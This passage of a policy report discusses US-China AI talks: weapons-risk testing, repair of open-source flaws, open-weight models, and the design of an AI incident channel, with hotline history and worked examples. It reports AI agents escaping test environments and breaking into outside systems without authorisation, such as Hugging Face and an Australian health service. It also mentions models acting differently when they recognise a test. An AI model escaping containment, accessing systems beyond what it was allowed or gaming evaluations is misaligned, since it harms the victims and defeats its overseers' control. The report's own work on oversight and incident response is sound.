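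Both sides would first have to explain what they are measuring. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found "quite strong overlap" between the two countries' concerns about AI and these weapons, in documents collected in April 2024. But the American documents were mostly about uplift, or how much AI would help someone make such weapons, while Chinese organisations tended to treat the subject as dangerous content. CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in its model tests, in the same category as gambling and pornography.

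A content test, which checks whether a model produces banned material, and an uplift test, which measures whether it helps someone build a weapon, can give opposite results. A model might pass the content test by refusing every forbidden question, yet fail the uplift test because it corrects the mistakes of someone who is building a weapon but never mentions it. Another model might fail the content test without helping anyone, because it repeats a school textbook fact that appears on a list of banned content. If officials exchanged only the words "pass" and "fail", they could seriously mislead each other.

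Chinese officials' interest in the weapons risk is also hard to judge from these documents. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 AI safety standard but removed the passage from a later draft. Chinese experts have been more direct since then. In May 2026 Xiao cited biosecurity as a field in which AI could give non-state groups the ability to attack.

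The screening of DNA orders is probably the easiest practice to compare. Companies that make DNA can check whether an ordered sequence resembles part of a known pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. A customer whom an American company turns away may try a Chinese one, so each country benefits when the other screens properly. Officials could compare what companies must ask, which customers need extra checks and whom companies should alert after refusing an order.

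AI companies do some screening themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about biology and cybersecurity. American officials could tell Chinese counterparts which broad categories such safeguards cover and how often they block legitimate researchers by mistake, but could not share the phrasings that get past them, the test questions or the known gaps in DNA screening. Export controls add a legal limit, because they cover some technical knowledge about pathogens and toxins as well as the materials.

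The two sides may therefore be able to share only rough ratings from parallel tests. Even this requires some trust, since a government could report a low rating for a dangerous model and the other would struggle to check it. Reporting a high rating is awkward too, because it reveals an ability the other side's military might want.

### Repairing open-source software

AI models can now find flaws in open-source software. A developer runs a model over the public code and reports what it finds to the program's maintainers, who publish a repaired version. The fix benefits everyone who uses the program. Chinese and American banks can both install it without trusting each other's governments, because their engineers can inspect the repair themselves.

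Software maintainers have limited time to repair flaws. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading freely downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. If a closed model found 1,000 flaws and maintainers could repair 150 a month, 400 would still be open after four months to anyone who downloaded a model able to find them. After seven months, maintainers would have repaired them all. More money for maintainers would help as much as better tools for finding flaws, and each government could provide it without the other's permission.

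So far the American effort has been mainly national. Bessent said in May 2026 that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair vulnerabilities and would then work with regional and community banks, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which helps organisations strengthen their systems against attacks that Mythos makes possible, had grown by July to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none of the organisations was Chinese.

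Suspicion of state hacking is the main obstacle to closer cooperation. A flaw is most useful to a spy before it is repaired, so if American officials gave Chinese officials a list of unrepaired flaws, they would have to trust that no Chinese agency would exploit them. Chinese officials would face the same problem if they gave the Americans such a list. In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude model in a spying campaign. China routinely denies such accusations and makes similar ones against the United States.

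Governments can still disagree about whether an attack is "non-state", because a criminal gang may sell stolen data to an intelligence agency, or a state may hire the gang. To show who was behind an attack, investigators may have to reveal how they traced it. The two governments can also end up arguing about intent, as they did over the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking. The Straits Times reported that on 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks. In the reported remarks, he did not say whether the attackers were criminals or officials.

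Legal restrictions on both sides also hinder joint repair work. Chinese regulations in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to tell the industry ministry about a flaw within two days of learning of it. They also restrict researchers from passing undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the US government still limited Mythos 5, the more capable version of the model, to approved American users in July 2026. A Chinese engineer could not legally run it, so a joint repair team would lack one of the best tools.

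This work may require less cooperation than Kimmel thinks, because the two governments don't need to exchange the flaws. Developers in each country could report them privately to the maintainers, and the talks could settle how much time maintainers get before anyone publishes the details. The governments would still have to agree on who else may see a report. Chinese product makers must inform their ministry, while American intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use. Both sides would be more likely to keep a promise that covers only the flaws AI companies find than one that covers every flaw a government knows about.

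### What "best practices" for testing could mean

In his New York speech of 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share "best practices" for testing models and keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times, but he did not list the practices in the reported remarks. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese embassy in Washington used more general language, calling for the two countries to communicate, coordinate and "prevent the security risks of AI", according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. "Best practices" is therefore an American description of the agenda and may not refer to an agreed list.

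An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers choose a danger, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and decide what result would be alarming. They write tasks, try to get the model to complete them, and score the answers, often comparing them with what people achieve without the model. A red team works without a fixed set of tasks.

The two sides could share information about each step of testing, but **elicitation**, which means getting a model to do its best, is especially sensitive because a technique that helps a tester see a dangerous ability can also help an army use it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and later became part of how some models work.

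Governments can reveal information about their testing methods even if they share only scores. Suppose the American and Chinese governments test the same model on the same hacking tasks, and the Americans report a success rate of 60% while the Chinese report 20%. Chinese testers would learn that a much better technique exists and roughly how much it raises the success rate. Any government that wants this hacking ability can also use a scored test to measure its progress.

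Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols easier for rivals than joint testing. A protocol is a written procedure, and it can record what both sides already know. Joint testing is harder because it may give visitors privileged access to models and test systems, which they could tamper with. The researchers suggest testing less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content, but these have little to do with misuse by terrorists.

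Methods for checking the tests themselves are a better compromise. A model that saw the test questions during training will score too high, whatever the subject. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested discussing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, as well as sandboxes, the closed computing environments used to test and contain models. Every tester needs to solve these problems, including one looking for weapons risks, and the solutions don't reveal how to build a weapon. At the same event, China Daily reported, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because the data for it is lacking. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

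Both countries have bodies that could exchange testing methods. The most likely American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In China, CAICT runs evaluations and TC260 writes safety requirements for AI services, including tests before release. Another Chinese standard calls for tests against attackers who see only a model's answers and those who control its internal workings, so Chinese testers already have terms for red-teaming. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese testing requirements applied to AI systems generally, while the American documents concentrated on powerful models with both civilian and military uses. The experts would therefore need to agree on which models to discuss.

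The United States and China would also need to agree on whose practices count as best. In May, Bessent talked about using "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then rolling them out to the world. Cai Cuihong wants an exchange of evaluation methods and red-teaming, and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. A first meeting could avoid this dispute if each side presented one of its own tests for the other to criticise. Each might learn something without having to adopt the other's rules.

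### What unofficial experts and testing networks have achieved

Scientists from both countries have issued joint statements more often than they have run joint tests. In Beijing, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series, issued a statement that set "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. At a later meeting in Venice, participants recommended research on ways to verify claims about AI systems. These statements are not binding, but officials can reuse their wording.

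Both governments also took part in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence. Its interim version appeared in May 2024 with the backing of 30 countries. Researchers in the two countries also share much of the relevant knowledge without any diplomacy. Bucknall and colleagues found that Chinese researchers have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

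The practical testing described here took place between friendly governments. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began that November without China, ran a pilot exercise that used British and Singaporean software to test Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download. The testers looked at areas such as general knowledge and performance in different languages.

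American and Chinese testers could repeat that exercise at little risk. If both sides download the same model, neither has to let the other into its laboratories, and testing on a harmless subject would reveal little about how either side elicits a model's capabilities. They could compare scores, find out why they differ and correct the method. The exercise would show whether two teams that distrust each other can produce comparable results, though not which models help terrorists.

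### The dispute over openly released Chinese models

Many of the best candidates for such tests are Chinese **open-weight** models, which American officials already regard as a source of danger. The developers of an open-weight model publish its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and can't take them back afterwards. Hedlin writes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and that users can often remove their safeguards easily.

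American critics object to more than the missing safeguards. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, independent tests found Chinese open models much easier to manipulate than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Chinese officials present openness as a benefit to the world. In July 2026, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In November, Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" when she criticised the American-led supply chain pact (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

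Neither country is as united as this suggests. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi turned next in the same speech to ensuring "security and controllability", and that Chinese AI regulation gives equal emphasis to development and security. By October, a Chinese proposal for new export controls had raised fears that Beijing might cut off foreign access to the models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can cut off access but is not doing so now.

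In the United States, the Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the idea that open models are inherently dangerous and warns that restrictions would harm innovation and liberty. The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to release more open models, on a predictable schedule and after independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

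The dispute could still split the agenda, because it changes what "misuse by third parties" means. Bessent's stated aim in May 2026 was to make sure that non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models". A company can refuse suspicious customers access to a closed model, but once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them, including terrorists and criminals. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would require Chinese companies to stop publishing their most capable models. Chinese negotiators would probably treat that as an attack on their industry and offer instead to discuss the people who misuse models.

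The two sides might then end up with separate agendas under one heading, with Americans discussing how companies release models and Chinese officials discussing how criminals use them. Testing before release is the topic that best connects the two. It matters more for an open model than for a closed one because a mistake can't be undone. Asking what a Chinese company checks before publishing a model also doesn't tell it to stop publishing. Experts could also work on safeguards that still function after a user modifies a model. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of such models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from collaboration.

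A common rule for responding to bad test results would be much harder to agree on. An American company whose model fails a weapons test can keep the model on its own servers and sell supervised access. A Chinese company that relies on free distribution to win users would lose more by doing the same. Beijing is therefore likely to accept shared tests well before it accepts a shared threshold for withholding a model.

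That could change as the models improve. China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. Criminals can use a downloaded Chinese model against a bank in Shanghai as easily as against one in New York, so Chinese officials have their own reasons to worry about misuse.

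## How a channel for AI incidents would work

Testing before release will miss some dangers, and an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) can escape during the tests. If an agent does damage abroad, the government of the country it came from may need to warn the other government within hours, using an agreed line called an incident channel.

### What the two governments agreed

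Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents at their September 2026 summit, and each government described it in one sentence. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the channel and the AI dialogue as a single item. Bessent later explained that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models.

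The governments still have not published the alert threshold or the message format. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they also had not said who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert. The closest to a public threshold is a proposal by American officials, reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), to send alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. This does little to define the threshold, because each government decides for itself what threatens its security.

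The proposal followed several cases in 2026 in which AI agents entered outside computer systems without authorisation. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June, but that it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

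A line between Washington and Beijing would have carried neither alert, since one victim was a company based in New York and the other was in Australia. But an agent that leaves its test environment could also enter a Chinese network, and Chinese officials would have more reason than Australian ones to suspect an attack.

### From the company to the other government

Somebody at an AI company first has to notice that something has gone wrong, which can take days. The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier.

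Detection is harder still with open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can examine the logs, but the developer of a downloadable model can't see what other people do with it. Suppose somebody in a third country runs a Chinese model on rented American servers, and it damages an American hospital. The Chinese developer would know nothing about it, and it isn't clear that the model would count as one of China's "own" in Bessent's sense.

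The company then has to tell its government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. **Neither country has quite the rules it needs.**

The nearest thing to such a channel in the United States is a California law passed in 2025. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. State officials may forward reports to the federal government but don't have to. The law covers loss of control over a model only when it causes death or injury, so a company whose agent shut down a hospital's records system without hurting anyone might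 argue that it had nothing to report.

Chinese rules set shorter reporting deadlines, but they are designed for the victims of cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had at most one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have had four. A Chinese AI company whose agent damaged a foreign network, but whose own network kept running normally, might have no duty to report it. China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but the plan is for officials and doesn't oblige companies to report them.

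In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published by the think tank IAPS, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh call both countries' reporting systems underdeveloped. They would start work on the channel anyway, because AI risks are growing quickly and the systems could take too long to mature. Starting negotiations early makes sense, but a channel that opened before reporting rules were in place would depend on companies disclosing incidents voluntarily.

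Once officials know about an incident, they have to judge whether it is serious enough to pass on. The available proposals differ widely:

| Proposed by | What would justify an alert |
|---|---|
| Triolo | An agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country |
| Kyle Chan | Serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital |
| Elmgren and Koh | A danger to life or property that requires an urgent, large-scale response |

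An intrusion like the Australian one would meet Triolo's test if it happened in China. It would probably fail the other two tests, since OpenAI found no sign that it had exposed patients' records and nobody needed an emergency response. Another proposal, *Incident reporting*, covers disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Officials would find that threshold easier to apply than a word like "serious", but those in the sending country may not know how long a foreign hospital has been disrupted.

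Governments may also prefer not to find out about an incident. The government whose company caused the damage decides whether to send the alert, and it has a reason to classify an embarrassing incident as minor. This would be harder if technical staff classified incidents using written criteria. For the most serious cases, such as an incident affecting nuclear command and control, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both leaders should be told quickly.

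The alert goes from one country's contact point to the other's. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests advanced models for the government. For the Chinese end, they suggest the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration, the main AI regulator. The ministry is the State Department's natural diplomatic counterpart but lacks technical expertise. If the two Chinese bodies share the job, they will need to agree in advance on who reads messages that arrive overnight.

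*Incident reporting* lists what the form should contain:

- a model card, which is a developer's description of a model's abilities and limits
- the nature of the failure
- whether the agent is contained
- the impact
- the follow-up measures

The receiver urgently needs to know whether the agent is contained. The model card can wait, and for an unreleased model it might reveal abilities the company wants to keep secret. The form also needs agreed definitions in both languages. An American engineer might write "contained" to mean that the agent can't spread, while a Chinese engineer takes it to mean that somebody has switched it off.

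The receiving office should confirm receipt of the message at once, without having to accept its claims. Its engineers can then block the agent, warn other possible victims and send back questions. This step fails if a duty officer needs political permission to acknowledge a message. Elmgren and Koh recommend the Cyberspace Administration partly because it could pass an alert to technical experts without first sending it up the political chain.

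Afterwards, the two sides would review what happened. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren list such reviews as one of four functions of a standing dialogue, along with shared definitions, routine exchanges and notification procedures. A review can easily turn into an argument about blame. *Incident reporting* recommends a confidential, non-punitive system. That might keep the governments talking, but it wouldn't stop a hospital harmed in the incident from demanding compensation, and an American company that expects a lawsuit will be careful about what it puts in writing.

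### An agent in a hospital, hour by hour

Chan's hospital example is useful because the damage is obvious to the public and doctors can't wait long for an explanation. In this hypothetical case, an American company's AI agent shuts down the patient records of a hospital in Chengdu, and both governments have a channel that works well.

*Illustration: a hospital failure with a working channel*

| Hour | What happens |
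|---|---|
| 0 | The agent leaves its test environment and shuts down the hospital's records. Nobody at the company notices. |
| 1 | The hospital diverts ambulances and reports the failure to Chinese officials. |
| 3 | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States. |
| 5 | The company's engineers notice the agent, stop it and find the hospital in its logs. |
| 6 | The company calls the federal government. |
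| 8 | American officials decide that the incident meets the threshold and send the form. The Chinese duty officer acknowledges it within minutes. |
| 10 | Chinese engineers confirm that the traffic stopped at hour 5, and ask what else the agent reached. |
| 14 | The Americans name two other Chinese networks, and the operators check them. |
| 30 | The hospital gets its records back. |

Hours 3 to 8 are the most dangerous. Chinese officials know that an American machine has shut down a Chinese hospital, but they can't tell whether a company lost control of an experiment or an intelligence agency rented the servers. They may publicly accuse the United States or prepare to retaliate. Either step would be awkward to reverse once the form arrives.

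The Chinese side could shorten this period by sending the first message. At hour 3 it could give the American contact point the time of the failure and the servers' addresses, and ask whether any American company recognised them. American officials could then contact the companies while the agent was still running. Bessent has spoken of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models, but a channel that also accepted questions from the victim would work better, especially when the developer hasn't noticed the incident.

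Slow reporting rules would ruin the timetable. Under California's law, a company could wait until hour 29 to report the case if it treated it as an imminent danger to patients, and would have 15 days if it treated it as an ordinary incident. *Incident reporting* proposes a 48-hour window, which gives a company ample time to find out what happened but is too late to help a hospital.

### Telling an accident from an attack

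A prompt alert is evidence of an accident as long as an attacker is less likely to send one. Suppose Chinese officials think that, of 100 failures like the one in Chengdu, 60 would be accidents and 40 American attacks. They expect a prompt alert after 80% of accidents and a false one, sent as cover, after 20% of attacks.

*Illustration: what an alert tells the receiver*

| | Accidents | Attacks | Chance that it was an attack |
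|---|---|---|---|
| An alert arrives | 48 | 8 | 14% |
| No alert arrives | 12 | 32 | 73% |

The alert lowers the Chinese estimate of the chance of an attack from 40% to 14%, but silence raises it to 73%. The channel itself creates this danger, because without it Chinese officials would learn little from silence. Once they expect alerts, they may treat silence as a sign of guilt, even if the American government has nothing to report only because a company hasn't told it anything. Opening the channel before domestic reporting works could therefore make some incidents worse.

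An alert is not evidence of an accident if an attacker would send one just as often. If attackers sent false alerts after 80% of attacks, the Chinese estimate would stay at 40% whether or not an alert arrived. An intelligence agency that had attacked a hospital would have a good reason to call the attack an accident, and officials in both countries are used to hearing the other side deny hacking.

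The sender can make an alert more believable by including information that would spoil an attack. If the Americans explain how to shut the agent out and name the other networks it has entered, they give up most of what an attacker would have gained, and Chinese engineers can check the details themselves. A statement that no official ordered the operation is less convincing, because the sender gives up nothing by making it and the receiver cannot test it.

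Some of the most convincing details are also sensitive. A full list of networks would show Chinese officials how capable the American agent was, and confirming the list would show the Americans where Chinese defences had failed. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Elmgren and Koh would keep arguments about responsibility out of the channel and send clearly hostile state acts elsewhere. They are right that a technical office shouldn't have to handle a dispute about espionage. But at hour 3 nobody in Beijing knows whether the act was hostile, so the channel has to accept incidents that may turn out to be attacks. Otherwise each side would stop using it when it most needed an explanation.

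### How many alerts to send

The right threshold for sending an alert depends on how many false alarms the receiver can tolerate. Suppose companies in one country record 1,000 unusual events a year that might affect the other. Only 20 are dangerous, but officials can't be sure which ones when they decide whether to report them.

*Illustration: three thresholds applied to 1,000 events*

| Threshold | Dangerous events reported | Dangerous events missed | False alarms |
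|---|---|---|---|
| Low: any unauthorised access | 19 | 1 | 294 |
| Middle: an essential service fails for an hour | 16 | 4 | 49 |
| High: an urgent, large-scale emergency | 8 | 12 | 5 |

If missing a dangerous event is as bad as 50 false alarms, the middle threshold is best. Its 49 false alarms and 4 missed events are together as bad as 49 + (4 × 50) = 249 false alarms, compared with 344 for the low threshold and 605 for the high one. The low threshold becomes best once a missed event is as bad as about 82 false alarms. A missed event that might start a military crisis is surely worse than that, which seems to favour reporting almost everything.

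The calculation assumes that somebody reads every alert properly. If the receiving office can investigate only 100 alerts a year and picks them at random, it will look into about 6 of the 19 dangerous events reported under the low threshold. Under the middle threshold, it could investigate all 16 that are reported. Staff who find that 15 out of 16 alerts are harmless may also start to treat the next alert as routine, even if it concerns a hospital that is out of action.

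The channel should therefore have more than one threshold. The two sides could put minor intrusions in a weekly summary and save urgent alerts for agents that are still active or have stopped an essential service. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers, each with its own procedures. The summaries would also give each office a record of the other's small admissions, which might make the first serious alert easier to believe.

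### Lessons from older hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly diplomatic messages travelled. According to Lawfare, Soviet diplomats in Washington had depended on a telegraph company's runner to carry their messages. The hotline carried written messages, which were easier to translate accurately than speech and gave leaders time to think. Operators tested it every hour.

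In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. An AI alert would have to do something similar. The Soviet military could see the aircraft but couldn't tell why they were there, and Johnson's message explained this before anyone in Moscow had to guess.

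The hotline was for leaders in a crisis. In 1987, the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to exchange routine notices, such as those about missile launches, in a standard format. Their staff use the same forms each time, so they know what a normal message looks like and notice when one is missing. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices of missile launches.

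The American centre has a director from the State Department and a deputy who is a senior military officer. Elmgren and Koh suggest an AI version in which the deputy would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They also want the two sides to use the channel regularly outside emergencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Treaties and other agreements specified what each side had to report through the nuclear centres. An AI channel would be voluntary at first, so either side could stop reporting without breaking an agreement.

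In 2013 the American and Russian governments set up three links for cyber incidents. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software, their nuclear risk reduction centres would pass on questions about worrying incidents, and a phone line would connect a White House official with a counterpart in Russia's Security Council. The arrangement kept technical work separate from political conversations. An AI channel could do the same, so that engineers could keep comparing logs during disputes between more senior officials.

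The cyber links were much less useful against deliberate action, because a communication channel cannot make a government admit to something it did on purpose. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The Russian government received the warning but continued to deny responsibility.

The American and Chinese militaries have had their own Defense Telephone Link since 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, as Kimmel recounts. China's defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Calls on the leaders' hotline had also gone unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade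 in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

Kimmel fears that an AI hotline would meet the same fate. The defence link also requires 48 hours' notice for a call. If the Americans had requested one at hour 8 in the Chengdu case, the two sides would have spoken at hour 56, more than a day after the hospital had recovered.

Lawfare has proposed an AI hotline for both civilian and military systems, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. Elmgren and Koh want a civilian channel because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political disputes. It seems best to divide the work between civilian and military channels. An incident affecting a hospital's computers needs a line that doesn't go through a defence ministry. Godek and Elmgren would have existing defence channels handle military AI in the physical world, which would include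 a collision involving an uncrewed boat. Xinhua reported in September that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The unanswered calls are also a reason to begin with a written message between technical offices. A defence minister who takes a call makes a political gesture that his government may want to withhold. A duty officer can receive a form without anyone agreeing to talk, and the hospital's engineers can use the information in it even if Beijing never replies.

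## How a working group is set up and its task defined

A working group could write the form that a duty officer needs to send an alert, since presidents don't do that kind of work. The two governments must first settle which ministry runs the group, how senior its chairs are, who else attends and what they may discuss. They also need wording that both sides read the same way, a list of things to produce and a calendar.

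### The leaders' mandate

The mandate is the sentence or two in which leaders order the talks, and it limits what a delegation can raise without exceeding its instructions. After Biden and Xi met at Woodside in 2023, their governments described the mandate differently. Brookings noted that the White House wrote of the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety", while Xinhua listed only "establishing a dialogue between governments on artificial intelligence" among the areas for closer cooperation. Only the American version gave the dialogue a purpose. When Chinese diplomats proposed joint research in Geneva, the Americans may have thought the Chinese were changing the subject, but nothing in the Chinese version ruled it out.

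Someone senior also has to turn the mandate into a meeting. Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, did this in Bangkok in January 2024 by agreeing to hold a first round of talks (Sun and Liu, *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, 2024).

Officials have announced the 2026 dialogue at least three times. The two governments agreed to establish it in May and again in September, and on 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent said they had launched it. Leaders can keep announcing a dialogue with no stated task because nobody can show that it has failed. The September mandate is also broad. It covers "risks and benefits", and the word "benefits" gives Chinese officials a reason to ask for joint research or access to American models.

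A better mandate would name a topic, an office on each side and a date. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, lists five results it wants the United States to seek from talks on pacing AI, including a working group with a meeting date. A date for a named group would at least have made it harder for both governments to stay silent about the missing November round.

### The lead ministry and the rank of the chairs

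National security and foreign ministry officials led the Geneva talks in 2024. In 2026 the talks moved into the economic channel run by Bessent and He Lifeng.

| | Geneva, 2024 | Economic channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Officials below cabinet rank | A cabinet secretary and a vice premier |
| Technical expertise | Strong on the American side only | None visible in public |
| Military expertise | Within reach, through the National Security Council | Weak, with no sign of defence officials |
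| Exposure to trade disputes | Chips came up anyway | High, since the same people negotiate tariffs |
| Habit of meeting | None | Regular contact since early 2025 |

The economic channel's main advantage is that its chairs can reach their presidents and already know each other, whereas the Geneva delegations had no working relationship to build on. By July 2026, Bessent and He had been meeting regularly for a year and a half about tariffs, rare earths and TikTok, according to Transport Topics (2026).

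However, senior officials have less time, and a vice premier won't spend two days defining "contained". Before the September meeting there was a rumour that China would send someone even more senior, Cai Qi of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. MacCarthy and Schonander worried that this would give a technical exchange a political tinge. They quote Paul Triolo's warning that political authority "only helps if both sides bring real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise".

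The two countries also quarrel through the economic channel. On a call on 30 July, He expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures, while Bessent pressed him on rare earths and farm purchases. In *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026), Axios quoted a person familiar with the talks who accused China of creating risks for American companies and said its "continued escalations will have consequences". The quarrel didn't prevent the two men from holding their first conversation about AI seven weeks later. Global Times reported that AI shared the agenda of that round with tariff cuts, the new trade and investment boards and the extension of an earlier arrangement made in Kuala Lumpur.

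The Geneva talks suggest that moving the dialogue away from trade officials wouldn't keep chips out of the discussion. The economic channel may even handle that problem better, because the chair can refer complaints about export controls to a trade session the same day. The Americans in Geneva had no other session to offer.

The Treasury lacks the staff it would need. The government's model testers work for the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China. According to The Straits Times, Bessent had spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over those restrictions, but played them down in November. Military questions are even further from his department's work, though he announced the Shenzhen understanding on them.

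The two governments could keep the advantages of the economic channel if Bessent and He sponsored the group and officials two or three levels below them chaired it. The chairs would have time to read drafts and the right to call their sponsor when they got stuck.

### Members and scope

In Geneva the two delegations didn't match in expertise. If an engineer asks a diplomat how Chinese testers isolate a model, the diplomat can only promise to pass on the question. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to send senior officials with authority and technical experts from the main agencies. The two sides could easily avoid another mismatch by exchanging lists of members' jobs, if not their names, a few weeks ahead. The same members should also meet often, because MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to build lasting ties between the two governments' specialists.

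One reason to keep a working group's scope narrow is the limited speaking time. Suppose two delegations meet for six hours and interpreters repeat everything, which leaves three hours for the delegates themselves to speak. If the agenda has six topics, each side gets 15 minutes per topic, about enough to read out a prepared statement. A single topic would give each side 90 minutes.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offered advice on scope in April 2024, 17 days before the Geneva meeting. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) called regular, repeated and reliable contact the hardest thing to achieve. It accepted that Chinese officials would complain about export controls and American officials about human rights abuses, and advised the group to let them do so briefly and then move on. The full text, which The Diplomat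 published, recommends four subjects:

- standards and procedures for testing AI systems
- ways to share information about safety incidents that the other side will believe and act on
- procedures for when a drone stops communicating while both navies are nearby
- how each country puts human control of nuclear launches into practice

The blueprint recommends that the group share and agree to existing testing standards, because writing new ones would need more technical members than either side was likely to send. This is still good advice. But the blueprint doesn't specify which ministry should lead, who should chair or how often the group should meet, which is a large gap in a plan for a working group.

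The blueprint also misjudged which agreement would be easier. It described shared testing standards as politically achievable and called a nuclear agreement "more fraught". The nuclear sentence came within seven months, but as of early December 2026 there is no public sign of an exchange of testing standards. Such standards need a group of specialists who keep meeting, which never existed, while two presidents could settle the nuclear sentence themselves. Testing has also become more sensitive. In 2024 the blueprint could describe it as mostly civilian and predict candour for that reason, but the tests that matter most now measure whether a model can break into a network.

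### How wording fails: the 2015 cyber agreement

Choosing the right members and scope won't help if the two sides agree on wording they can't apply. The best-documented case is the agreement on commercial hacking that the United States and China reached on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit. McConnell noted in *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* that the governments issued parallel statements. The American one was part of a long White House fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), whose list of subjects began with Afghanistan.

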